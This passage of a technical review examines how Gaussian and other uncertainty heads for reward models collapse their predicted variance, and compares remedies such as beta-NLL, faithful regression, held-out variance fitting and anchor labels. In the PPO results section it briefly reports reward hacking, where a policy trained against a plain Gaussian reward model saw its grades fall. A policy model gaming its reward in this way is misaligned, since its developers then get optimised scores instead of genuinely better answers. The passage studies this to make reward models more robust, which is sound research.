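Beta-NLL also makes a spike harder to notice. With a memorised label and β = 0.5, the loss is 0.919 at σ = 1, −0.138 at σ = 0.1 and −0.037 at σ = 0.01, so the training curve shows no sign of collapse. The sudden jumps in loss that can accompany spikes also become rarer, since at β = 1 the step in the mean no longer depends on σ. Seitzer and colleagues recommend monitoring the ordinary NLL instead, and developers should compute it on held-out data.

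Beta-NLL works well for its intended purpose. In the sliding-object task, β = 0.5 improved the test log-likelihood and reduced the root mean squared error to 0.0064. That error was a third of the error with the ordinary NLL and slightly lower than with squared error. But Jordahn and colleagues found that the variance still collapsed in larger networks. When they predicted the energy of the lowest unoccupied orbital in QM9, the test NLL was 81.4 with beta-NLL and 212 with the ordinary NLL. Multiplying all the variances by one constant brought both NLLs to about −2.3.

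### Faithful regression

Stirn and colleagues wanted a guarantee that adding a variance output would not make the mean worse. Their method, faithful regression, trains the mean with squared error and stops the variance output from changing the shared backbone. The loss for one grade is

r² / 2 + (log σ + r² / (2σ²) + 0.919),

where the part in brackets treats the mean and the backbone's vector as constants. They prove that the mean then receives exactly the same updates as in a model without a variance output.

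The variance output still minimises an ordinary Gaussian NLL around that mean. Its optimum for a single label is still σ² = r², and the gradient with respect to log σ is still 1 for a memorised label. A mean trained with squared error can also memorise labels, so the guarantee also applies to a mean that has memorised every grade.

Blocking gradients from the variance output to the backbone gives some protection against collapse, because training can no longer rearrange the backbone's vectors to isolate one response and give it a very small σ. The protection is weak in a large model, because a linear output layer that reads 4,096 numbers can set a separate σ for as many as 4,096 responses without any change to the backbone.

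Both effects appear in their results on the Boston housing data. Compared with the ordinary NLL, faithful regression lowered the root mean squared error from 0.374 to 0.304 but raised the held-out NLL from 2.04 to 17.4. A model with σ fixed at 1 had an NLL of 0.965. Stirn and colleagues nevertheless count faithful regression as best or tied on log-likelihood for all 11 datasets in that test. They compared only models whose means were about as accurate as those from squared-error training. They also used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions and is barely affected by a few very bad predictions, though those predictions could matter most for policy training.

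On the orbital-energy task, Jordahn and colleagues measured a test NLL of 417 for faithful regression, about twice the value for training with the ordinary NLL. Rescaling lowered it only to −1.85. They suspect that a backbone trained only for the mean discards information needed to predict the variance.

### Student-t heads

A Student-t distribution looks like a Gaussian with heavier tails. It has a centre μ, a scale s and a number ν, the degrees of freedom, and a smaller ν means heavier tails. The NLL of one grade is

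log s + ((ν + 1) / 2) × log(1 + r² / (νs²)) + a constant that depends on ν.

If r is zero, the middle term vanishes and the loss falls without limit as s shrinks. For any other residual, the best scale is s = |r|, whatever ν is. So a Student-t head with a free scale has the same degenerate solution as a Gaussian head.

Heavy tails also make disagreeing ratings less effective at preventing collapse. If k ratings of a response equal the predicted centre and m ratings differ from it, the total NLL behaves like (k − νm) × log s as s approaches zero, so it falls without limit whenever k is greater than νm. With ν = 2, three ratings of 3 and one of 4 are enough for a collapse, whereas a Gaussian fitted to the same ratings has a σ of 0.43. Ratings often equal the predicted centre exactly when they are whole numbers, and a network that also predicts ν can lower it until the condition holds.

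A Student-t spike is also harder to detect on held-out data than a Gaussian one. With ν = 3 and s = 0.01, a grade one point from the centre has an NLL of 12.6, compared with almost 5,000 for a Gaussian with σ = 0.01. The Student-t spike gives a better average NLL than s = 1 if more than about 71% of raters choose the central grade, whereas the threshold for the Gaussian was 99.9%.

Heavier tails do prevent a dissenting label from producing an extreme gradient. At s = 0.01 and ν = 3, a residual of 1 produces a gradient of about 4 for the mean, compared with 10,000 under the Gaussian. In tests by Seitzer and colleagues on 12 standard datasets, a Student-t head had the best log-likelihood or tied for it on ten, compared with three for the Gaussian NLL. Each had the best accuracy or tied for it on only five.

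A Student-t distribution is an average of Gaussians whose precisions follow a gamma distribution. If the network predicts that gamma distribution for each response without constraint, it also controls the scale and can shrink it to zero. Stirn and colleagues describe an alternative, from a 2020 paper by Stirn and Knowles, that changes this result. The developer fixes a prior for the precision, and the loss penalises predicted distributions that differ from it.

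The loss then cannot fall below the NLL at the centre of the Student-t distribution that the prior implies. With a gamma prior whose shape and rate are both 1.5, that distribution has ν = 3 and s = 1, so the minimum loss for one grade is 1.00. The best expected variance is 1.5 for a memorised grade and 2 for a grade with a residual of 1. As with an explicit penalty on the variance, the variance for a memorised response comes from the developer's prior. Seitzer and colleagues report that one version roughly doubles training time.

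### Fitting the variance on held-out data

A network cannot have memorised labels that it never trained on. Jordahn and colleagues use this to avoid the collapse, with the following procedure:

1. Train a model that predicts only the mean, using squared error, and stop when its accuracy on held-out data is best.
2. Freeze the whole model.
3. Run the held-out examples through it, recording the residuals and the internal vectors at several layers.
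4. For each of those layers, train a linear output followed by softplus to predict the variance, using the Gaussian NLL on the held-out residuals.
5. Average the resulting Gaussians, which all have the same mean.

Jordahn and colleagues credit the basic idea to a 1994 paper by Nix and Weigend, who fitted the variance of a small network on held-out data. Nix and Weigend then trained the mean and variance together in a last phase, which Jordahn and colleagues leave out.

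The expected squared residual on new data is the variance of the ratings plus the squared error of the predicted mean. Suppose the network predicts 4 for a held-out answer that raters would grade 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared residual is 2, so the best σ is about 1.41. A memorised training response with similar internal vectors would get a similar σ, although its predicted mean would still be wrong. The fitted variance therefore includes the network's typical error, which makes it more useful for caution but less accurate as a measure of disagreement between raters.

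The table compares this procedure with networks that learned both outputs on the training data. Jordahn and colleagues rescaled those networks using the same held-out data. Lower values are better.

| Prediction task | Ordinary NLL, rescaled | Beta-NLL, rescaled | Variance fitted on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| QM9, energy of the lowest unoccupied orbital | −2.28 | −2.27 | −2.30 |
| QM9, internal energy at absolute zero | −2.93 | −2.86 | −3.46 |
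| QM9, polarisability | −1.36 | −1.40 | −1.04 |
| UTKFace, age | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.25 |
| California Housing, price | 0.546 | 0.434 | 0.519 |

The poor polarisability result may come from the mean, since the squared-error model had an average error of 0.077, compared with 0.044 for the network trained with the ordinary NLL. Elsewhere the held-out procedure came close to the best method or beat it.

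Fitting the variance separately also worked on existing models that would be too expensive to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues added variance outputs to two chemistry models that other researchers had trained on about 100 million molecules. With 10,000 held-out molecules, the test NLL fell from 0.290 with a constant variance to −1.36 for one model, and from −0.354 to −1.94 for the other. A developer could add a variance output to an existing reward model in the same way, though none of these experiments tested this.

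#### How much data it needs

For QM9, Jordahn and colleagues held out 10,000 molecules, one for every 11 in the training set. On one of the energy targets, their procedure beat the rescaled networks with as few as 200 held-out molecules, although they had expected small held-out sets to favour rescaling, which fits only one number. Many reward-model projects already hold out that much data to decide when to stop training. Holding out 5% of a dataset of 12,000 pairs would provide 600 pairs, or 1,200 responses. The developer should hold out whole prompts, and should also keep a separate test set because the held-out labels are used to fit the variance.

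#### The variance output can overfit too

With 1,200 held-out responses and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear output can match σ to every held-out residual. Some of those residuals may be exactly zero by chance, because the grades are whole numbers. The procedure therefore needs its own safeguard, such as weight decay or early stopping. In their tests with small held-out sets, Jordahn and colleagues fitted the variance on 80% of the held-out data, used the other 20% to choose the number of steps, and then refitted it on all of the data for that many steps.

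More flexible variance outputs did badly. On the internal-energy target, a small neural network with light weight decay had a test NLL of 6.32, compared with −3.47 for the average of linear outputs. Even a single linear output that took every layer as input had an NLL of 2.07 on one of the large chemistry models, worse than a constant variance.

Averaging the densities of five outputs limits the harm from a spike in one of them, provided another gives a reasonable σ. The averaged density is at least a fifth of the highest of the five, so the NLL for any example exceeds that of the best output by at most log 5, or 1.61. Averaging also made the intervals somewhat too wide. Across 13 prediction tasks, the 90% intervals contained 94.3% of the test labels.

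#### Which layers to use

Suppose every rater gives a bland answer a 3, while a controversial answer gets half 1s and half 5s. Both average 3, so training a network only on the mean doesn't push it to represent them differently. If its last layer gives them the same vector, no output computed from that layer alone can predict different variances for them. Earlier layers may still distinguish them.

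In most of the networks, intermediate layers predicted the variance better than the last one. But on ten of the 13 tasks, a well-tuned small neural network on the last layer did just as well as the intermediate layers, so the last layer usually contained the information in a form that a linear output could not use. In one of the two large chemistry models, which uses the transformer design common to language models, all the layers worked about equally well. A reward model might behave similarly, but a developer would have to compare the layers to find out.

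The held-out variance does not always detect unfamiliar inputs well. On the internal-energy target, it detected molecules from another dataset with an AUROC of 0.709, compared with 0.914 for the network trained with the ordinary NLL. On the energy gap between two orbitals, the held-out variance did better, with 0.893 against 0.698. Policy training produces unfamiliar text, so a variance fitted on ordinary held-out responses may not grow when the policy drifts.

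#### Rescaling alone

The best constant for rescaling the variances is the held-out average of r²/σ². Rescaling takes little compute and corrects a collapse that affects all responses equally, but it can make things worse if only a few responses have spikes. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 held-out responses have accurate variances and one has σ = 0.01 and a residual of 1. The average is about 11, so rescaling makes the 999 accurate standard deviations 3.3 times too large but raises the σ of the spike to only 0.033.

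### Squared error on a sampled reward

The regression version of URM and the heads of BRME train on the squared error of a sampled reward, μ + ασ. Because α has mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

r² + σ².

If raters differ, the average of r² includes the variance of their grades, but that variance does not depend on σ. The exact optimum is therefore σ = 0 for every response, however much raters disagree and whether or not the network has memorised anything. Maximising the likelihood at least moves σ towards the size of the residual.

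The variance shrinks slowly, however. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to log σ is 2σ², which weakens quickly as σ falls. With very small steps of size η,

1/σ² after n steps = 1/σ² at the start + 4ηn.

Starting at σ = 1 with η = 0.001, the variance is still 0.2 after 1,000 steps, and σ takes about 25,000 steps to reach 0.1 and 2.5 million to reach 0.01. This slow decline could explain why some variance remains after one epoch of training. Sampling also adds noise to each gradient. For σ = 0.1 and a residual of 1, the gradient has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.2.

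Less reassuringly, Lou and colleagues found that after one epoch of training with this loss, σ became very small, with a magnitude of about 0.01, while the likelihood-trained version kept a reasonable variance. This value is ambiguous because their σ formally denotes the logarithm of the standard deviation, in which case 0.01 would mean a standard deviation of about 1. Since they describe a shrinking variance, they probably mean the standard deviation itself.

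Their settings show how the choice of optimiser could affect how far σ falls. They used batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.000002, so an epoch of 24,000 responses has about 375 updates. Suppose the output layer takes 4,096 inputs of typical size 1, and all responses have similar vectors, so that each update lowers σ for all of them. Under plain gradient descent, σ would fall from 1 to about 0.27. Adam could lower it to about 0.05, even if the backbone did not change.

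#### Does a shrinking σ measure confidence?

Yan and colleagues argue that σ falls during training because its expected gradient is always positive. But that gradient depends only on σ, so it is the same whether the label is right or wrong and whether raters agree or disagree about the response. Any differences in σ between responses must come from how strongly updates for other responses affect each one.

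That could make σ a rough measure of familiarity, since it would stay large on text unlike the training data and fall on common kinds of text. Lou and colleagues interpret it this way. With enough training, even this information would disappear, because σ would approach zero everywhere the updates reach.

#### The comparison in URM

Lou and colleagues compared the two losses on RewardBench, starting from two existing reward models with eight billion parameters each. The table gives the overall scores.

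| Model | Starting from Skywork | Starting from Fsfairx |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| URM with a single score per attribute | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| URM trained by regression on sampled rewards | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| URM trained by likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |

Regression on sampled rewards scored 1.2 and 2.3 points higher. These scores measure ranking accuracy, not the quality of σ.

The comparison is also uneven because the regression model averages the weights of two models trained with different random seeds, while the likelihood model is a single model. Lou and colleagues report that averaging helped the regression model considerably but made the likelihood model worse, so part of the gap may come from the averaging. They suggest that the random rewards act as useful noise during training. This is possible early on, but the noise can have little effect once σ is near 0.01. They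 also expect likelihood training to do better on data noisier than HelpSteer2, which this comparison does not test.

### Heads without a density

A loss based on probabilities or on distances, instead of densities, has a lower limit of zero, but the model can still become overconfident.

#### A Gaussian over binned grades

The smallest change is to keep the Gaussian head and train it on the probability mass of each grade, with a 1 getting all the mass below 1.5 and a 5 all the mass above 4.5. Once the model has memorised a grade of 3, the NLL approaches zero as σ shrinks. The gradient with respect to log σ is 0.92 at σ = 1, 0.09 at σ = 0.2 and only 0.000015 at σ = 0.1, so plain gradient descent practically stops shrinking σ somewhere between 0.2 and 0.1. If another rater gives the same item a 4, the NLL is 5.1 at σ = 0.2 and 15.1 at σ = 0.1.

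Training can shrink σ to zero even when raters disagree, if their grades are neighbours. Suppose a response has one 3 and one 4 in the training data. A Gaussian with mean 3.5 and σ close to zero has half its area on each side of the boundary between the two grades, so it gives each grade a probability of one half. No distribution can fit these two ratings better, so σ shrinks to zero. It stays away from zero only when the ratings span more than two neighbouring grades.

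The grade probabilities are still correct in this case, so a developer should ignore σ and calculate the standard deviation from those probabilities, which gives 0.5.

An ordinal head is similar but learns the boundaries between grades. If it uses one σ for all responses, it cannot shrink σ for a single response, but it can still become overconfident by moving the boundaries further apart.

#### A probability for each grade

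A categorical head predicts a probability for each of the five ratings instead of a mean and σ. It can represent raters who split between 1 and 5, which a single Gaussian cannot.

If a response has only one rating, the loss is still lowest when the head gives that grade a probability of 1. Suppose the network reaches 0.99 for a 3 and divides the rest equally among the other four grades. The standard deviation of the predicted grade is then 0.16, and the NLL is 6.0 if a second rater gives a 4. This prediction is overconfident, but far less damaging than a Gaussian spike. Several ratings per response give the head a finite target, because the best probabilities are then each grade's share of the ratings. Zhang and colleagues' five-grade classifier is a head of this kind.

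#### Quantile regression

A quantile head predicts several cut-off values, such as the grade below which 10% of ratings would fall. For the quantile at level q and a predicted value t, the loss is q × (y − t) if the label y is above t and (1 − q) × (t − y) if it is below. The true quantile minimizes this loss when there are many ratings, but when there is only one, that rating minimizes the loss for every quantile, so the predicted interval has zero width.

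The quantile loss is bounded, but its gradient doesn't shrink as the interval narrows. If the 90% quantile starts one grade above a single label, it moves down by 0.1η at each step, where η is the learning rate, and reaches the label after 10,000 steps at η = 0.001. Quantile heads therefore need the same protection against memorised labels as Gaussian heads.

Lou and colleagues describe the quantile regression in Dorka's 2024 reward model as a variant of their own regression on attributes. However, when raters disagree and the data contain enough of their ratings, the quantile loss favours a wide interval, while Lou and colleagues' squared error on a sampled reward favours zero spread.

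### The fault that each method cures

| Method | Effect on a memorised grade | Fault it cures | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-NLL | σ falls towards zero, often more slowly | Poor means where the variance is large | Spikes that its own loss hides |
| Faithful regression | σ falls towards zero | Variance training that harms the mean | Spikes |
| Student-t head, free scale | Scale falls towards zero | Extreme gradients from outlying grades | Spikes, even with some disagreement in the data |
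| Student-t head, fixed prior on the precision | Expected variance stays positive | Infinite likelihood | The prior largely sets the variance |
| Rescaling on held-out data | σ changes by the same factor as all others | Wrong overall scale | Isolated spikes |
| Variance fitted on held-out data | σ reflects errors on similar held-out responses | Variance that depends on memorised labels | Memorised means; overfitting to the held-out labels |
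| Squared error on a sampled reward | σ falls towards zero, as it does for every response | Infinite likelihood | σ does not measure disagreement |
| Gaussian over binned grades | σ falls, but the gradient fades | Infinite likelihood | Overconfidence; σ misses splits between neighbouring grades |
| Categorical head | Probability approaches 1 | Infinite likelihood; inability to represent camps | Overconfidence |
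| Quantile head | All quantiles meet at the grade | Infinite likelihood | Intervals of zero width |

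## Fixing scale and variance when only comparisons are available

Many developers have only comparison data, which causes two problems for a Gaussian head. Under the Thurstone loss, the unit of μ and σ is arbitrary, and on pairs that the network orders correctly, the loss keeps falling as σ shrinks relative to the gap between the means. Several simple steps each fix part of these problems. A more ambitious method adds coarse quality labels for individual responses.

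### Fixing the origin and the unit

The usual way to fix the origin is to make the rewards sum to zero or to set one item's reward to zero. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, illustrates the second option with students' choices among six European business schools. With Stockholm set at 0, London's estimate is 0.982 and Paris's is 0.561, so the model gives London a probability of Φ(0.421) = 0.66 of beating Paris. Adding 10 to all six estimates would leave every such probability unchanged. As Cattelan points out, two people can make identical choices even though one likes every option and the other dislikes them all.

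In a reward model, subtracting the average predicted mean over a fixed set of responses makes the means from different training runs comparable but doesn't change σ.

Statisticians usually set the unit by fixing the noise. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) sets σ = 1 in a Thurstone model with one σ for all items. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) instead mentions setting the coefficient of one measured feature to 1. A Gaussian head is meant to predict a separate σ for each response, so setting every σ to 1 would make it pointless, but a developer can fix the σ of one reference response or the geometric mean of σ. The geometric mean is easy to fix after training by dividing every μ and σ by it. This changes no preference probability and gives uncertainty thresholds and deductions the same unit in every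 run.

Neither convention prevents the variance from collapsing on a single response. If the geometric mean of σ over 1,000 responses is fixed at 1, one σ can fall to 0.01 while the other 999 rise by only about 0.5%. On separable data, where some setting of the network orders every pair correctly, the means can also grow without limit while the average σ stays fixed.

Correlation between raters' opinions of two responses creates a further ambiguity. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) allows such correlations and finds that different covariance matrices can give the same variance for every difference. Suppose each of two answers has σ = 1 and their covariance is 0.75 because some raters are generous to both. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.5. Generosity that raters apply to both answers cancels in the difference, so comparisons can't reveal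 it. A Gaussian head that assumes independence would therefore fit σ = 0.5 for each answer, even if its unit were exactly right.

### Keeping more of each judgement

Training on the share of votes instead of the majority verdict gives split pairs a finite best ratio of mean gap to combined σ. Fang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label using ordinary Bradley-Terry models, and vote shares usually gave better-calibrated probabilities. On PersonalLLM, a dataset whose votes come from ten reward models, a one-billion-parameter model trained on vote shares had an NLL of 0.759 on the PPE-P benchmark, compared with 1.232 when trained on majority verdicts. But with an eight-billion-parameter model and HelpSteer2, majority verdicts gave the lower NLL, 0.669 compared with 0.732.

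Unanimous pairs still push the ratio to infinity. *Label smoothing* prevents this by replacing a label of 1 with a slightly smaller number. With a label of 0.9, the best-fitting ratio is 1.28. But every unanimous pair then gets the same target, whether four raters agreed or forty. Adding half an imaginary vote to each side accounts for the number of raters. Four votes to none become 4.5 out of 5, or 0.9, while forty to none become 0.988, which gives a ratio of 2.25. Both methods make the ratio finite but don't fix the unit, since a mean gap of 0.0128 with a combined σ of 0.01 gives the same ratio as a gap of 1.28 with a σ of 1.

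Data on how strongly raters prefer one response to another can fix the unit of the scale. In the models that Cattelan reviews for graded comparisons, the rater's answer depends on which cut-offs the difference in utility exceeds. Zhang and colleagues used fixed cut-offs in their KL-trained model and treated a difference below 0.5 as a tie. If two responses have equal means and half the raters call a tie, the combined σ must be 0.74, because a zero-mean Gaussian with that σ has half its area between −0.5 and 0.5. With a combined σ of 0.01, practically every vote would be a tie. This works only if the developer fixes the cut-offs in advance, because a network that learns them can shrink the cut-offs, means and standard deviations together. Even with fixed cut-offs, the best σ is again zero if every rater calls a tie.

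### Penalising large rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a penalty on squared rewards gives the Bradley-Terry loss a single finite minimum. Under the Thurstone loss, applying the same penalty only to the means pushes all the means and standard deviations towards zero together. Dividing every μ and σ by ten leaves the preference probabilities unchanged but cuts the penalty to a hundredth, so the total loss keeps falling as they shrink. A developer who penalises the means therefore also has to fix the scale, for example with a penalty on (log σ)².

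Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace overfitting in Bradley-Terry models to internal vectors whose lengths vary too much. To restrain extreme rewards, they propose *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation*, which penalises the rewards in each training batch when their sum is far from zero. With the penalty, accuracy on difficult preference tasks rose by more than five percentage points. After policy training, the language model's answers were 40% shorter and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, was 7% higher.

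However, large rewards can also sum to nearly zero. If every preferred response gets +M and every rejected one gets −M, each batch sums to zero for any M. The penalty fixes the origin and may discourage outliers during a normal run, but on separable data the gaps between preferred and rejected rewards can still grow without limit. Hong and colleagues tested single-score models, so their results don't show how the penalty affects a predicted σ.

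### Distilling from an explicit reward model

Fisch and colleagues avoid infinite rewards in DPO by giving the policy numerical targets. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train the policy with the loss

(difference between the target rewards − difference between the policy's implicit rewards)².

If the target difference is 2, the loss is lowest when the implicit difference is also 2, and any larger value increases it. The method works on unlabelled pairs, so the supply is practically unlimited. Fisch and colleagues also propose a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Once rewards are large, increasing them further hardly lowers the DPO loss, so this penalty can favour finite ones.

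The same loss could fix the unit of μ, although they did not test it on Gaussian heads. If the target gap is 2 and raters split three to one, the combined σ has to be 2 / 0.674 = 2.97. But μ would take its unit from the target model and inherit any errors in that model's rewards. When raters are unanimous on a pair and the gap is fixed at 2, the Thurstone loss still falls as σ approaches zero.

### Two quality thresholds for each response

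Fang and colleagues fix both the origin and the unit by adding labels for individual responses. They choose two thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂, and label each response according to whether its utility reaches each one. These *anchor labels* sort responses into three classes, which amount to bad, normal and good. Under a Gaussian model, the probability of reaching a threshold is

q₁ = Φ((μ − τ₁) / σ) and q₂ = Φ((μ − τ₂) / σ).

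Let z₁ and z₂ be the standard normal quantiles of q₁ and q₂, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. The two equations become μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂. Subtracting the second from the first removes μ, which gives

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and ten people judge a response. One puts it below −1, five put it between −1 and 1, and four put it above 1. Then q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.4, so z₁ = 1.28 and z₂ = −0.25. The solution is σ = 2 / 1.53 = 1.30 and μ = −1 + 1.30 × 1.28 = 0.67.

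A second response has q₁ = 0.99 and q₂ = 0.25, which gives μ = 0.55 and σ = 0.67. The model predicts that raters would prefer the first response 53% of the time, so comparing the two directly would reveal almost nothing. The anchor labels show that opinions of the first response vary about twice as much. A single threshold would not be enough to determine μ and σ, because q₁ = 0.9 alone is consistent with any σ if μ = −1 + 1.28σ.

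Fang and colleagues note that if the thresholds are too close together, the two labels are nearly redundant, and if they are too extreme, nearly every response gets the same label. For the first response, suppose sampling error makes q₂ 0.02 too high. The estimate of σ then rises from 1.30 to 1.35 with thresholds at −1 and 1, but to 2.05 with thresholds at −0.1 and 0.1.

#### The joint loss and the source of the labels

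The training loss is

preference loss + λ × anchor loss.

The preference loss is the Thurstone NLL on vote shares. The anchor loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the response's class, which is 1 − q₁ for the bottom class, q₁ − q₂ for the middle and q₂ for the top. This is the Gaussian over binned grades from the previous section, with three bins. Fang and colleagues set λ = 0.1 when they trained language models.

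Public preference datasets rarely include such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with three AI systems. One was Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with three billion parameters. The other two were language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which graded each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, such as factual correctness and completeness. A weighted average of the six grades gave each response one score. For each source, they subtracted the average score and put the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles, so a quarter of the responses were in the bottom class, half in the middle and a quarter in the top.

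Each source scored each response once, and the DeepSeek models ran at temperature 0, which minimises randomness in their answers. Each label is therefore one judge's rating of a response and contains no direct information about disagreement.

#### The convergence theorem

Fang and colleagues prove that the estimated mean and log σ approach the true functions as data accumulate. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t), the error in μ plus the error in log σ is at most

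C × [√(1 + 1/λ) × K^(−α/d) + (1/λ) × √((K + t)/n_pref) + √((K + t)/n_anc)].

Here K is the number of adjustable coefficients in each function, d is the length of the backbone's vector, α measures how smooth the true functions are, n_pref is the number of comparisons, and n_anc is the number of anchor labels. The first term is the error from approximating the true functions, and the other two come from limited data. With the best choice of K, the error falls in proportion to n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the smaller of the two sample sizes.

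This rate is very slow for long vectors. With α = 2 and d = 10, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. With d = 4,096, doubling the data reduces the error by 0.03%. The theorem also assumes a fixed backbone, but a reward model's backbone is usually trained. The theorem is best read as a proof that the anchor labels determine μ and σ in principle.

More importantly for collapse, the theorem assumes that log σ is bounded, both for the true function and for every function that training may choose. This assumption puts a floor and a ceiling on the variance. For example, if |log σ| cannot exceed 2, σ cannot fall below 0.14. The softplus output in the experiments does not impose these limits.

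### What the experiments found

Fang and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion parameters on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The table gives the share of RewardBench pairs that each model ranked correctly. The last column shows the best of the three anchored models, which slightly biases the comparison in favor of anchoring.

| Backbone and training data | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | Plain Gaussian | Best anchored Gaussian |
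|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% |
| 3B, MultiPref | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% |
| 3B, HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| 8B, MultiPref | 72.6% | 78.3% | 83.1% |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.8% |

The table's gains over the plain Gaussian range from 0.6 points for the 8B model on HelpSteer2, where the plain Gaussian was already accurate, to 8.9 points for the 3B model on MultiPref. On PPE-P, the best anchored 8B models beat the plain Gaussian by only 0.4 points after training on MultiPref and 1.4 points after HelpSteer2.

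Ranking accuracy does not depend on σ, so judging the variance requires other tests. Anchor labels weakened the strong correlation between predicted means and standard deviations, which is encouraging but indirect evidence. Fang and colleagues also ran a simulation with known true values. The anchored model recovered both μ and σ better than the plain Gaussian, even when they corrupted up to 40% of the anchor labels. However, they drew each simulated label at random from the response's true utility distribution, so these labels contained information about spread, unlike the labels from Skywork and DeepSeek.

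They then tested the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref in two ways. In the first, *best-of-N* selection, a small language model generated up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, and the reward model selected one for each prompt. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, graded the selected answers in place of human judges. The anchored models selected better answers than the others, and ranking by a lower quantile improved the selections further. This is the best evidence that their σ was useful on real text, though it depends on one grading model.

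In the PPO test, UltraRM's grades for the policy trained with the plain Gaussian model soon fell, a sign of reward hacking, while the anchored models gave stable results. Grades also fell quickly with the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority verdicts, but Fang and colleagues do not report a decline for the Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares. Predicting a variance may therefore not be necessary to avoid this decline, and may be harmful without anchor labels.

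### How much comes from the extra information

The anchor labels come from capable judges, so an anchored model learns from more information than the models it is compared with. Fang and colleagues measured how well the three judges rank responses on their own.

| Source of the labels | Its own accuracy on RewardBench | 3B model anchored on it, MultiPref | 3B model anchored on it, HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
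| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 93.1% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86.1% | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.7% | 80.4% | 83.8% |

The plain Gaussian model trained on MultiPref is 73.2% accurate, and all three judges are far more accurate. Some of the model's improvement probably comes from copying the judges' judgments of quality. Fixing the origin and the unit cannot by itself improve accuracy, because neither changes which mean is higher.

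Copying cannot fully explain the gain, though. The model trained on HelpSteer3 with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more accurate than Flash itself, and Flash's labels led to better models than those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the more accurate judge. A fairer baseline would be a Gaussian model trained on the same comparisons and anchor labels with σ fixed at 1. If it matched the anchored model's accuracy, the gain would come from the judges' labels rather than the predicted variance. Fang and colleagues did not test this baseline.

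With half of the anchor labels, the anchored 1B models lost little accuracy and still beat nearly all the others on RewardBench.

### Can an anchored model still collapse?

Fang and colleagues do not analyse collapse. The argument here is a new derivation from their loss, and it assumes a network flexible enough to set μ and σ freely for every response.

When a response's label is cut from a fixed score, the label is always the same, and shrinking σ improves the fit to it, as with binned grades. For a response always labelled "middle", with thresholds of −1 and 1 and μ = 0, the anchor loss falls from 0.38 at σ = 1 to 0.047 at σ = 0.5 and almost zero at σ = 0.2. The same happens for responses in the top and bottom classes once their means are beyond the threshold. The network can therefore approach a perfect fit to every anchor label by shrinking σ toward zero. The formula for σ also gives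 zero, because q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 0 make z₁ − z₂ infinite. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that every class has a positive probability for every response.

Split votes do not always keep σ from shrinking. If raters split three to one over a pair, the best-fitting standardised gap is 0.674, and whether σ can shrink depends on the classes of the two responses. The second column shows what the share of each type of pair would be if the classes within a pair were independent.

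| Classes of the two responses | Share of pairs | Can both σs shrink to zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom | 12.5% | No |
| Top and middle, or middle and bottom | 50% | Yes, with both means at the shared threshold |
| Both in the middle | 25% | Yes |
| Both at the top, or both at the bottom | 12.5% | Yes |

If one response is at the top and the other at the bottom, fitting both labels with small σs requires a mean gap of at least 2. With σ = 0.1 for each response, the standardised gap is then about 14 and the preference loss is about 26, compared with 0.562 at the best standardised gap. The loss is this high because one vote in four dissents, so the σs cannot both be small. One σ can still collapse if the other grows. For example, means of 1.05 and −5.69 with σs of 0.01 and 10 fit the votes exactly, and fit the anchor labels better than any solution in which both σs are 10.

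Two responses in the middle class have no such protection, because nothing sets a minimum gap between their means. With σ = 0.01 for each, means of 0.0048 and −0.0048 give the recorded votes a probability of about 0.75, and the anchor loss is nearly zero. Dividing the means and standard deviations by ten preserves both values. The anchor labels make the collapse worse for such a pair, since they add a loss of 0.38 per response at σ = 1, and shrinking σ removes it.

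Variances can also collapse when the responses are in neighbouring classes. The mean of a top response can be just above the threshold at 1, and the mean of a middle response just below it. With equal σs and a standardised gap of 0.674, each anchor label has a probability of about 0.68, however small σ becomes. At σ = 1 the middle response's label would be slightly less probable, because part of its Gaussian would extend below −1. The split vote therefore prevents a perfect fit to the anchor labels but doesn't stop the collapse.

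Split votes prevent a joint collapse for at most about one pair in eight, and probably fewer, because raters disagree more often about responses of similar quality. Including a response in several pairs also gives some protection, as does the network's tendency to produce similar outputs for similar responses.

The collapse would also be slow, because the gradient shrinks as it does for binned grades, and λ = 0.1 makes it ten times smaller. Fang and colleagues trained for one or two epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. For these reasons, their σs may well have stayed at a reasonable size, which would be consistent with the benefit of ranking by a lower quantile.

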